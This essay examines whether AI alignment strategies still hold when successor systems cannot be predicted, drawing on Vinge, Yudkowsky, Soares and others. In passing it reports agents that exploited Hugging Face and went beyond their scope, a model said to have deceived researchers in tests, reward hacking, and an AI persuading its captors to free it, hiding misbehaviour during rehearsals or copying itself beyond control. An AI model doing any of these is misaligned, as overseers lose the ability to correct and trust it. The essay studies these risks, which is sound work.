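# Whether AI alignment strategies hold when AI behavior can no longer be predicted

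## What alignment strategies are and why successor systems matter

AI alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend and keeping them responsive to human correction. Researchers' strategies include oversight, corrigibility, verification and value learning, all of which require some knowledge of the system. That knowledge may become scarce, because AI systems are quickly growing more capable and their builders cannot always predict how the next one will behave.

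OpenAI ran into this difficulty in August 2026 while developing a model called Astra. After preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Separately, other OpenAI agents had exploited Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and putting its largest planned training run on hold. In the meantime, it planned to run smaller training jobs, watch how the resulting systems behaved, and gather evidence on whether the large run was safe to start.

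Nobody could test the model that the large run would produce, since the run had not happened. A decision about release is easier in this respect because the company already has the model and can observe its behavior. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to work much better without human help. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the new model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI held it back, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

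Training a model can be dangerous even if it is never released, because models now run code and use online tools during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for a model with "High" capability before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

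If a developer in OpenAI's position can no longer predict how its next system will behave, which alignment strategies would still justify going ahead? What would the developer need to know beforehand for each of them to work?

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from a very large collection of numbers, which are set by training rather than written by programmers. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output falls short of a target, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats these steps many times. This is why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a trained model, much as neuroscientists do with a brain, but they can't fully explain how the whole model works.

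In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another AI. Its score only approximates what people want, so a model can learn to earn high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. A model that searches for trains, compares prices, buys the ticket and emails the receipt is an agent, while one that only answers a question about train times hardly counts. Theorists often describe an agent by its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. The agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, suppose a courier agent values an on-time delivery at 10 and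 a long traffic jam at −20. If the highway has a 90% chance of an on-time delivery and a 10% chance of a jam, its average utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the agent prefers it to a back road with a certain utility of 6. Developers do not write a utility function into a modern AI model, and it is unclear how closely anything training produces resembles one. Utility functions matter mostly because much of the theory about very capable agents relies on them.

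Generalization is how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' training generalized only partly. According to Pachocki, they respected the boundary against tricking people into helping them, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had been taught in other settings. A person who understood the reason for that boundary would probably have seen that the same reason ruled out the other actions.

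Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment concerns whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone sets for it. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to high-level principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to mislead it. Value alignment depends much more on generalization, since nobody can list the unclear cases ahead of time.

A successor system is an AI that replaces an earlier one, whether people built it, the earlier AI built it, or both did. The capability gap is how much more able an AI is than whoever must predict, judge or correct it. The gap depends on the task. A model may be far better than its overseers at finding software flaws but worse at judging a delicate conversation. Pachocki points out that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything. He adds that as models pass people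 in more areas, it gets harder to tell exactly how capable they are, so a developer may be unsure how large the gap is.

### Four strategies

Oversight means that people check an AI's work, often with the help of other AIs, and then reward, correct or block what they find. Similarly, a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring might hire an inspector to check the electrician's work before paying for it.

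Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, and not to manipulate the people who correct it. A builder with this disposition stops when the client tells him to, even if he is halfway through a wall and sure the plan is good.

Verification, in its strictest form, means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification on every input the proof covers. For example, an engineer can show from the circuit diagram of a microwave oven's door switch that opening the door cuts the power whatever food is inside, as long as the parts work.

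In value learning, an AI infers what people want from what they say and do, rather than being given a fixed goal by its developers. A new cook learns a household's tastes this way, by noticing which dishes come back half eaten and who asks for seconds.

Developers combine these approaches and add security measures that limit what a system can access. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment training and security as safeguards that support one another. A sealed computing environment can limit the damage if an AI's aims turn out to be bad, though it does nothing to improve those aims.

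### Judging a system by its predecessors

Developers cannot study a system that does not exist yet, so they must extrapolate from earlier or weaker systems, as OpenAI did when it paused its largest run to study smaller ones. This works if whatever made the earlier systems behave well still does so as capability increases. Pachocki acknowledges that this assumption has little theory behind it. He writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

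OpenAI's models show how the inference can go wrong. In early September 2026, Pachocki judged GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Anyone who projected that improvement forward would have expected the next model in the line, GPT-6.1 Astra, to pass OpenAI's tests. Three weeks later, the company was holding it back. OpenAI discovered the problem by testing the finished model, which was too late to inform the decision to train it. Two steps in one company's product line are weak evidence for a general claim, and OpenAI may have raised its standard between them.

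Other industries handle such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Engineers certifying a new airliner can count on the same aerodynamics that held for the last one, but AI developers have no comparable scientific laws to carry over from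 one model to the next.

More testing helps, but only up to a point. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on what it would take to solve the alignment problem, observes that a developer may want to know how an AI would act if it were much more intelligent, but can't create that situation with the AI it has. The range of safe tests also shrinks as capability grows, even though the most capable systems are the ones that most need study. A system that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to at length, and one that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on ordinary computers.

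Carlsmith nonetheless thinks highly of behavioral testing, with good reason. Researchers can run an AI through a huge variety of situations at low cost, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change to its training, which they can't do with a human. He finds it plausible that AIs will soon undergo far more extensive behavioral evaluation than the people society trusts most. But all that data comes from situations that are available now and safe to test, so researchers still have to infer how a more capable successor would behave.

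AI is also taking over part of the work of building the next AI. Pachocki says research at OpenAI is increasingly automated and expects the systems of the next few years to drive more of their own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. When people design a training run themselves, they at least know what they rewarded and why. When an AI writes the training tasks, grades the answers and summarizes the results, much of what people know about the successor comes from its predecessor. If the predecessor does this work carelessly or dishonestly, that evidence will be unreliable. Yet Pachocki and Carlsmith both look to AI labor for the scientific progress that alignment still needs, so it may also be people's best chance of regaining the understanding they lose by automating the process.

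### Failures that people can and cannot undo

How much a developer must know in advance depends heavily on what happens if the developer is wrong. A failure is recoverable if people notice it, can still stop the system, can bear or repair the damage, and can change the design before they try again. OpenAI had not foreseen the Hugging Face incident, but by its account the failure was recoverable. The company halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then brought them back one at a time under tighter isolation. It also expanded its monitoring. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

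Recovery becomes doubtful if any of those conditions is missing. People may not notice the failure, because the AI hides what it did or because the work is too complicated for them to judge. Training can then make matters worse, because a grader that cannot detect a lie will sometimes reward it. People may notice the failure but be unable to stop the system, if it has copied itself to computers they do not control. The damage may be permanent, as it would be after the release of an engineered pathogen. A failure can also undermine the methods people would use to correct it, for instance when a misaligned AI has already helped to train its successor or to write the tests that the successor must pass.

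Carlsmith calls the extreme case "generalization without room for mistakes," in which an AI's good behavior in safe situations has to carry over to dangerous ones the first time. At some point a developer gives an AI real opportunities to escape human control and relies on it to turn them down. The developer cannot check directly that it will, because the only true test is to offer the opportunity, and there is no second attempt after a full loss of control.

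Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing the full landing. An AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. It is unclear how well small faults predict large ones, and an AI that cheats on its tasks will not necessarily try to seize power. These are good reasons to reject the view that first attempts always fail, but they transfer to AI imperfectly. The moon engineers had a reliable theory of how rockets move, and Pachocki says we lack such a theory for generalization. Confidence in a friend rests on long acquaintance and a common human nature, but a developer has little acquaintance with a new AI and cannot assume that it shares human nature.

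One success is not enough, because each more capable successor brings new dangerous situations that must be handled for the first time. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through 50 steps would be 0.99^50, or about 60%. The steps are surely not independent. Carlsmith notes that one success is evidence for the method behind it and that a safe, capable AI can help with the next step. Both should lower the risk over time, but a flaw that passes unnoticed from each system to the next would raise it.

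A strategy that permits repeated attempts therefore requires less foresight than one that must work the first time. The developer can be wrong about what the AI will do, find out, and adjust. But the developer still has to predict correctly, before starting, that any failure will be small enough to survive and visible enough to catch.

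## Which predictions about an AI an alignment strategy needs

Predicting that an AI's failures will be small and visible is different from predicting what the AI will do. People who call advanced AI unpredictable rarely say which kind of prediction they mean. The ambiguity goes back to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who is the idea's best-known source.

### Vinge's wall

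Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his recollection. He had in mind a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and he once tried to sell a similar one. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that extrapolation breaks down when a writer invents minds greater than his own.

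In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He expected that intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He wrote that science-fiction writers had felt it first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future."

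The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named this school of thought the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. In his account, its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so create a future much stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. He illustrated this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only if they played chess at its level.

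Being unable to predict a superhuman AI's moves does not imply the strong claim, that nobody can predict anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 1998 that if the strong claim were true, trying to make the arrival of superhuman AI go well would be pointless, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. Replying to Bostrom and other critics that year, Vinge defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. His intuition still favored the strong version, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the economist Robin Hanson, who held that a human-level mind could understand higher ones at least in a general way. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable." On the same mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) pointed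 out that even ants can predict some of what people do.

Vinge never quite gave up the idea of a wall beyond which the future can't be predicted. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, contains a 2008 interview in which he placed himself nearer to this "event horizon" view than most people. He added that the issue might be moot if humans became smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told Vinge in 1982 that he disliked the word "singularity" because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand everything as it happened. If Moravec was right, the point at which prediction fails depends on who is predicting.

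### Defining a prediction horizon

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity." One, the "prediction horizon," is that rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what people now know. Nobody could check that claim as stated, because some predictions would hold in almost any future. For example, an AI presumably won't send messages faster than light, however intelligent it becomes.

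A testable definition of a prediction horizon needs a target, a measure of accuracy and a baseline. The target is what is being forecast, such as whether a model will try to get around a restriction during a given task. The measure scores each forecast against what happens. The baseline is a simple forecast that ignores the particular system, such as the average across earlier models. The prediction horizon for that target is the smallest capability gap beyond which the average error of the best available forecasts is always at least as high as the baseline's. The horizon can also be measured in time, using the number of months ahead instead of the capability gap.

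Weather forecasters face a similar horizon, and how far ahead they can predict depends on what they are predicting. Their forecast of tomorrow's temperature is much more accurate than the average for the date, but their forecast for three weeks out is little better than that average. Yet they can say with great confidence that next July in Chicago will be warmer than next January.

Suppose earlier AI models tried to get around restrictions in 20% of test tasks. A forecaster who knows nothing else says 20% every time. Each forecast's error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where an attempt counts as 1 and no attempt as 0. This baseline has an average error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A better-informed forecaster has noticed that the current model mostly breaks rules when it is short of time, so she says 35% for the half of the tasks with tight deadlines and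 5% for the rest. If those figures are right, her average error is about 0.14. A more capable successor then tries to get around restrictions in 20% of tasks, whether or not the deadline is tight. If she keeps making the same forecasts, her average error rises to about 0.18, which is worse than the baseline. For her method and this target, the horizon lies between the two models.

She could not have known that in advance, because the scores are available only after the successor has acted. Predictions that beat the baseline may also not be good enough. If a developer needs to be sure that none of the tasks will end in a break-in, an improvement from 0.16 to 0.14 is not enough. Predictions can therefore become too inaccurate for a strategy well before the horizon.

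### Actions, outcomes, rates and properties

Each target of prediction has its own horizon, so it matters which kind a strategy needs to forecast. Consider an agent that books train tickets. An action prediction would specify its exact searches and clicks. An outcome prediction would be that the traveler ends up with a valid ticket to Lyon. A rate prediction might be that the agent picks the wrong date in one booking out of 500. A property prediction gives a limit that holds whatever the agent does. For example, the agent will not charge more than $200 to the traveler's card, because the bank declines anything above that.

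The $200 spending limit on the card holds even if the agent is far cleverer than the traveler and does things nobody thought of. The traveler can know this from how the card works, without knowing anything about the agent. But the limit prevents very little. The agent could still buy the wrong ticket or email the traveler's passport number to a stranger without spending more than $200.

Rates are easier to estimate, since developers can count how often something happens in tests. But a rate measured in one range of situations may change in another. A low rate is also different from a property, such as never doing a particular thing. If an agent does something terrible once in every 1,000 tasks, it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 independent tests without doing it. The developer would then see a perfect record and might conclude that the agent never does it.

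Predicting an agent's actions may not be enough to predict the outcome. For example, a person could know every click an AI will make to book a train ticket and still not know whether the train will run. People can also sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, which is the main reason to doubt that a smarter AI must be unpredictable in the ways that matter for alignment.

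### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture notes *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But they knew it would try to win. According to Arbital, when an agent is smarter than us, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

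Chess ratings quantify the second half of that claim. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The expected score is 0.50 with no lead, 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800. An amateur rated 1200 can guess a fair number of another 1200 player's moves, because they see much the same things on the board, but she can't predict who will win. Against a player rated 2000, she repeatedly sees the point of a move too late, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

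Arbital adds an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, the amateur writes down how likely she thinks each of Deep Blue's legal moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both machines, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a poor one that happened to be drawn, whereas a surprising move from Deep Blue means that it rated that move above the one she thought best, so she is probably in more trouble than she realized. Her probabilities leave out part of what she knows about Deep Blue, which is that it chooses its moves in order to win.

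Predicting an agent's outcome without predicting its actions depends on knowing its goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving someone to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. To do so, he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there. He doesn't need to know where the drive begins.

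The Elo calculation depends on knowing the program's goal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chess program with an 800-point lead is trying to win and a 10% chance that it is trying to lose, which it can do at least as reliably. Its expected score falls from 0.99 to at most 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. Making the program stronger barely raises this figure, which cannot exceed 0.90. At a 400-point lead, the amateur was unsure about both the program's skill and its aim, but with a large enough lead, her uncertainty is all about its aim. An AI's growing ability therefore makes outcomes easier to predict only for people who know what it is trying to do, and it makes a mistake about the goal more harmful.

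Chess is also an easy case for predicting outcomes from goals because the rules define winning exactly and nothing off the board is at stake. Someone who knows that the program will win still doesn't know which pieces it will sacrifice, but has no reason to care. The friend who is late for the airport, however, may run a red light, which can harm other people. Knowing an AI's goal helps us predict the outcomes the goal covers, but much of what people want from an AI concerns things the goal leaves out.

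(In very simple games the whole contrast disappears. Nobody can play noughts and crosses in a superhuman way, because ordinary people already know the best moves.)

### Whether alignment presupposes prediction

In a 2023 essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can know that an AI has the right goal without being able to predict its behavior. They conclude that the plan suggested by the chess case, to give the AI the right goal and stop worrying about what it will do, can't work. They start from a target set, the set of outcomes that people would accept. It may contain every future in which humanity survives, or only those in which an AI does not lie to its operators. Their "prediction problem" is to find ways to predict whether a future AI will bring about outcomes in the target set. They say that knowing a system is aligned means knowing what kinds of states it will work toward,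 so any solution to the alignment problem presupposes a solution to the prediction problem.

They accept that nobody has to predict every output, since an AI whose every output we could predict would be useless. They also anticipate the objection that we don't need to predict the next move of the Go-playing program AlphaGo as long as we know that it plays to win. They answer that knowing the goal means knowing a utility function, and that this knowledge is either circular or out of reach on each of three views of what a utility function is.

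On one view, a utility function just summarizes what a system tends to do. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Whether an AI wants to hurt people then depends on whether it tends to hurt people, so it is circular for a developer to predict its harmless behavior from its harmless goals. This is a fair point about definitions, but a developer could still learn about an AI's tendencies without circularity, from similar systems or from its internal workings. In the same way, a chemist knows that a dry grain of salt would dissolve in water because other grains have dissolved and because she knows what salt is made of. Such evidence gets weaker as the new system differs more from the old ones, which is just when the developer needs it.

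Other people think of a utility function as something a system learns in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers assume it values reaching the square, but it has learned to value the color. Outside the maze, with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground. Both goals produce the same behavior in the maze, so the trainers can't tell from its success there which one it learned. In a shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn writes that the trainers can either run the system to find out, which is fine for a chess program but not for a dangerous system, or find an independent way to predict what it will do.

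This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, but it shows a gap in current knowledge and not a circle.

If researchers could read the learned goal from the network's internal numbers, they would not need to predict any behavior first to know it. The discussion below *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* describes research on reading models' internals as "nowhere near this." Pachocki has more recently acknowledged that researchers can explain only small mechanisms inside a model, which suggests that they are still far from being able to read its goal.

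Kuhn says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade the model's outputs, does not make the model any more predictable, since nobody can know whether what it learned will carry over to new contexts. He has a point about new contexts. But in situations like those in training, developers can measure how often the model misbehaves before and after training, which helps them predict how often it will misbehave.

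Finally, engineers might build a utility function into an AI directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they call the idea "a technological fantasy," which it is for current models. However, even knowing the exact function would not be enough, because someone would still have to work out which outcome scores highest and whether the AI can reach it. For example, the developers of a courier agent might know every number it assigns to late deliveries and traffic jams, but fail to foresee that it will drive on the footpath through the park because they never thought of that route.

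The argument shows that developers can't avoid making predictions by assuming they know an AI's goals, because evidence for those goals is also evidence about how the AI will behave in situations nobody has seen yet. It does not show that such knowledge is impossible to get.

The argument rules out action prediction but also leaves open which other kind of prediction a developer needs, which depends on the target set. A developer who wants a working vaccine needs an outcome prediction. If people could tolerate one lie in a million conversations, a rate prediction is enough. If a single action outside the target set would be fatal, the developer needs a property prediction, or a predicted rate so low and so well supported that it serves as one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean toward the stricter requirements. They allow probabilistic forecasts in principle, but want proof that the forecasts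 fall within a stated margin of error. They also count a system as unsafe if nobody knew before deployment that it was safe, even if it turns out to be harmless.

An AI could be aligned by luck, without anyone being able to foresee it. Alignment strategies presuppose prediction in the sense that people need it to be justified in relying on the AI, and how much they need depends on what they rely on it for. A developer who chooses a more forgiving target set, such as all outcomes in which any failure is recoverable, needs less prediction. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can make even modest predictions about a much smarter system, and those who doubt it cite mathematical proofs.

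### Three grounds for confidence

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, considers a developer about to launch an AI with general abilities beyond those of humans. He asks what the developer thinks they know about the AI and why they think they know it. He wants at least even odds that the AI will perform a "pivotal act," one big enough to end the period in which somebody's AI might destroy the world. He does not ask for proof, which he considers an absurd standard. His deliberately crude example of a pivotal act is melting all the specialized chips that AI runs on. He sorts the possible answers into three grounds for confidence and thinks all three fail.

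The developer may rely on having reviewed the AI's output. If the AI only writes plans, and people have read the plan and are sure that it will work, the AI's motives no longer matter. This is close to predicting the AI's actions, except that the AI supplies the list of actions. Soares objects that people could not judge a plan as powerful as the one needed. If the plan gave instructions for making long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a protein factory, which then builds microscopic machines, a reviewer would struggle to confirm that the strands do this and nothing else. A real plan also branches. It might begin with building a laboratory and running experiments, then continue with whatever the AI decides after seeing the results. Anyone who approves such a plan is trusting decisions that the AI has not made yet, and needs some other reason to trust them.

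Understanding the AI's cognition could supply that reason. A developer who doesn't know what the AI will do might still know how it forms plans, which options it considers, and that harming people is never among them. This would support outcome predictions and perhaps property predictions. Soares objects that people train AI minds instead of building them and understand little of what goes on inside. He also expects things to go wrong by default, because AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power, and he does not see society pushing back hard enough. He considers this his weakest objection, and notes that many researchers are working on the problem for that reason.

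Another basis for trusting an AI is long precedent, where it has done many similar tasks and its developers have trained out the mistakes. This is rate prediction, and it is how people come to trust most machines. Soares can't think of a pivotal act with safe counterparts to practice on. He adds that an AI able to perform one could probably tell a rehearsal from the real thing, and would have reason to behave well in rehearsals whatever it wanted. A clean record would then be weak evidence of how the AI would behave during the pivotal act itself.

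Some proposals combine these grounds. In Soares's rough summary, the researcher Paul Christiano once hoped to build an AI's thinking from short, humanlike steps, so that people could trust the whole because they had long experience with the parts. Soares doubts that the first very capable systems will be built this way. He also asks why, even if they are, a chain of humanlike steps that can design a useful technology could not also design a weapon.

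He acknowledges that his case assumes an early system could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because a clever enough inventor could develop powerful technologies such as molecular machines. On that assumption, the task is enormous and unprecedented, and it has to go right the first time. He admits that he can't picture a slower transition in any detail, so he can't say where confidence would come from in one.

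A slower transition would weaken the three objections by different amounts. The objection to relying on precedent would weaken most, since each new task would resemble the last one and failures would more often be survivable. Precedent would still be fallible, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was only one step on from a model that OpenAI thought well aligned. Reviewing output would also work better on smaller plans, especially where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The objection to relying on an understanding of an AI's cognition has little to do with speed, except that a slower transition would give researchers more time to study that cognition.

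### The required-foresight test

Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted statements about the future of AI into types, count a plan as a conditional prediction: if someone carries it out, they will achieve a certain goal. An alignment strategy is a plan in this sense, so it involves a prediction even if it makes no forecast of the AI's actions. Its required foresight is what people must know about a future system, before that system acts, to be justified in relying on the strategy. To find it, one can ask three things of any strategy:

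1. What must people know before the system acts? The answer should name an action, outcome, rate or property, the situations it has to cover and how accurate the forecast has to be.
2. How could they know it? They might review the system's output, understand its workings, rely on precedent or prove something about it. Some of this evidence is available before training, and some only once the system exists.
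3. What happens if they are wrong? The failure may be recoverable, or they may get no second attempt.

Confinement, which Vinge discussed in a 1993 paper, is a good test case. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. In ten years, the masters would do about as much thinking as the prisoner does in five minutes. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

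Confinement requires secure walls, which engineers can inspect without knowing anything about the AI. Vinge's story shows that it also requires that no message the AI could send would persuade its readers to let it out. This second condition covers every possible message and how people would react to it. The available evidence comes from weaker persuaders, and if an AI escapes and copies itself, developers may not get another chance to contain it. Developers can reduce how much they need to predict by limiting what the AI can say, for example to yes or no answers to questions they choose, but they also lose most of what they built it for. Vinge expected the same trade-off from rules built into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted version, and he thought that competition would favor the more dangerous one.

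## Arguments that smarter agents cannot be predicted

Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument for his claim that smarter-than-human agents would make the future unpredictable. Other writers have since offered several arguments, some as mathematical proofs. These start from quite different premises, and most rule out less prediction than their conclusions suggest.

### Whoever predicts every move could play as well

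The best-known argument generalizes the point about Deep Blue. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gave the idea the form of a proof by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is smarter than any person.
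2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. That contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all of the decisions. Someone can predict that a superintelligence will answer "4" when asked for two plus two without being as smart as it is. So the proof shows that each person will fail to predict at least one decision, but not how many they will miss or whether those matter. A defender can reply that the misses will be concentrated where the system finds something that the person doesn't, which is also where people most want its help. An amateur who guessed 95% of Deep Blue's moves would still get about two wrong in a 40-move game,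 and those two might well be the moves that beat her.

A person with enough time could make the same decisions as a smarter agent without being as smart. A reader of Arbital's page pointed out that a person could, in principle, carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. If a program examines 100 million positions a second and takes three minutes over a move, someone who spent a minute on each position would need about 34,000 years to reproduce the move. She would predict it exactly without getting any better at chess. Arbital allows for this by limiting the claim to people who predict "without machine aid."

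AI developers do have machine aid, because they hold the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can run a second copy. If the copy gets the same input, random draws and arithmetic, it gives the same output, so the developers learn exactly what the original will do. But they have to give the copy the inputs that the original will receive, and an agent's later inputs depend on how people and websites respond to its earlier actions. Running a copy also doesn't help if running the system is itself dangerous. Developers can't use this method to predict a successor that nobody has trained yet, because it has no weights to copy.

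The principle also applies only in what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a rich domain, where more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Chess is a rich domain, but noughts and crosses isn't, because people can search it completely. Guessing a random 40-digit password isn't one either, because no wrong guess is better than another and a smarter guesser has no clues to use.

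A superhuman AI in a rich domain will probably be "cognitively uncontainable." Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses the term for an agent with more possible strategies than people can hold in their minds. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people don't, so they wouldn't recognize its plan as a good one even after seeing it. Someone in the eleventh century could understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to do the same. An agent may be uncontainable in one domain but not another. A chess novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but she knows it won't knock the board over.

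Yudkowsky adds that an AI can surprise people without being smarter than they are, if it searches options that they find hard to explore. A small capability gap therefore doesn't guarantee that people can predict what a system will do.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He cites research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple grid programs whose exact behavior can be so complex that the only way to learn it is to run them. The research found that the large-scale behavior of some of these programs can still be predicted. Yet Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility." His proof doesn't support that, because it doesn't rule out limits that work without prediction. The $200 limit on the ticket-booking agent's card holds even though nobody predicts its purchases, and the proof leaves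 open whether similar limits could cover more important things.

### A worse model of the world

Yampolskiy's proof assumes a superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to a system only slightly smarter than its developers. The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* uses reinforcement learning theory to extend the argument to gradual increases in intelligence. It relies on the idea of a world model, an agent's internal picture of how its environment works and what its actions will lead to.

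1. An agent needs a good world model to act well in a complex environment, and more intelligent agents have better ones.
2. An agent's choices depend on its world model, so anyone who wants to predict the choices has to capture the model.
3. A less intelligent predictor has a worse world model.
4. A worse model cannot accurately reproduce a better one.
5. So an agent's choices become harder to predict as it becomes more intelligent, and impossible to predict once it is sufficiently more intelligent than the predictor.

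Suppose a taxi passenger's year-old map doesn't show a new tunnel. The driver knows about the tunnel and takes it. The passenger knows the destination and knows that the driver wants the fastest route, but still predicts the wrong turn.

Intelligence may not require a world model, since some reinforcement learning agents simply learn which actions lead to reward in which situations. The essay grants this but argues that a model lets an agent explore efficiently and learn from less data, so agents that do well in complex, changing environments will tend to have one. That seems likely, though it doesn't show that intelligent agents always have good models.

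The claim that a predictor must capture the whole model is less plausible, because different models often lead to the same action. The passenger's old map, for example, works as well as the driver's except on trips where the tunnel is faster.

The claim that a worse model can't reproduce a better one also conflates a model of the world with a model of the agent. A patient knows far less about hearts than her cardiologist, but she can predict from past visits that he will order an ECG if she reports chest pain. A defender of the argument could reply that she is relying on precedent, so her predictions will fail when the cardiologist's knowledge leads him to do something new. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to choices that depend on something only the better model contains.

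A less intelligent predictor might also make up for a worse model by thinking faster or more simply. According to the essay, however, the more intelligent agent will usually have faced stronger pressure to think quickly and efficiently, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. This is convincing for a person who predicts unaided, but less so for a developer who can use a week of computing to predict a choice that the agent makes in a second.

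The essay then applies the same reasoning to the agent's value function, its estimate of how much future reward it can expect from each situation. Because these estimates depend on the world model, they also become harder to predict as the model improves, although good approximations may still be possible. But an agent's estimates are different from its goal. Someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win may not know how it rates a mid-game position. A better model changes the ratings but can leave the goal unchanged, so the argument doesn't show that goals become harder to know.

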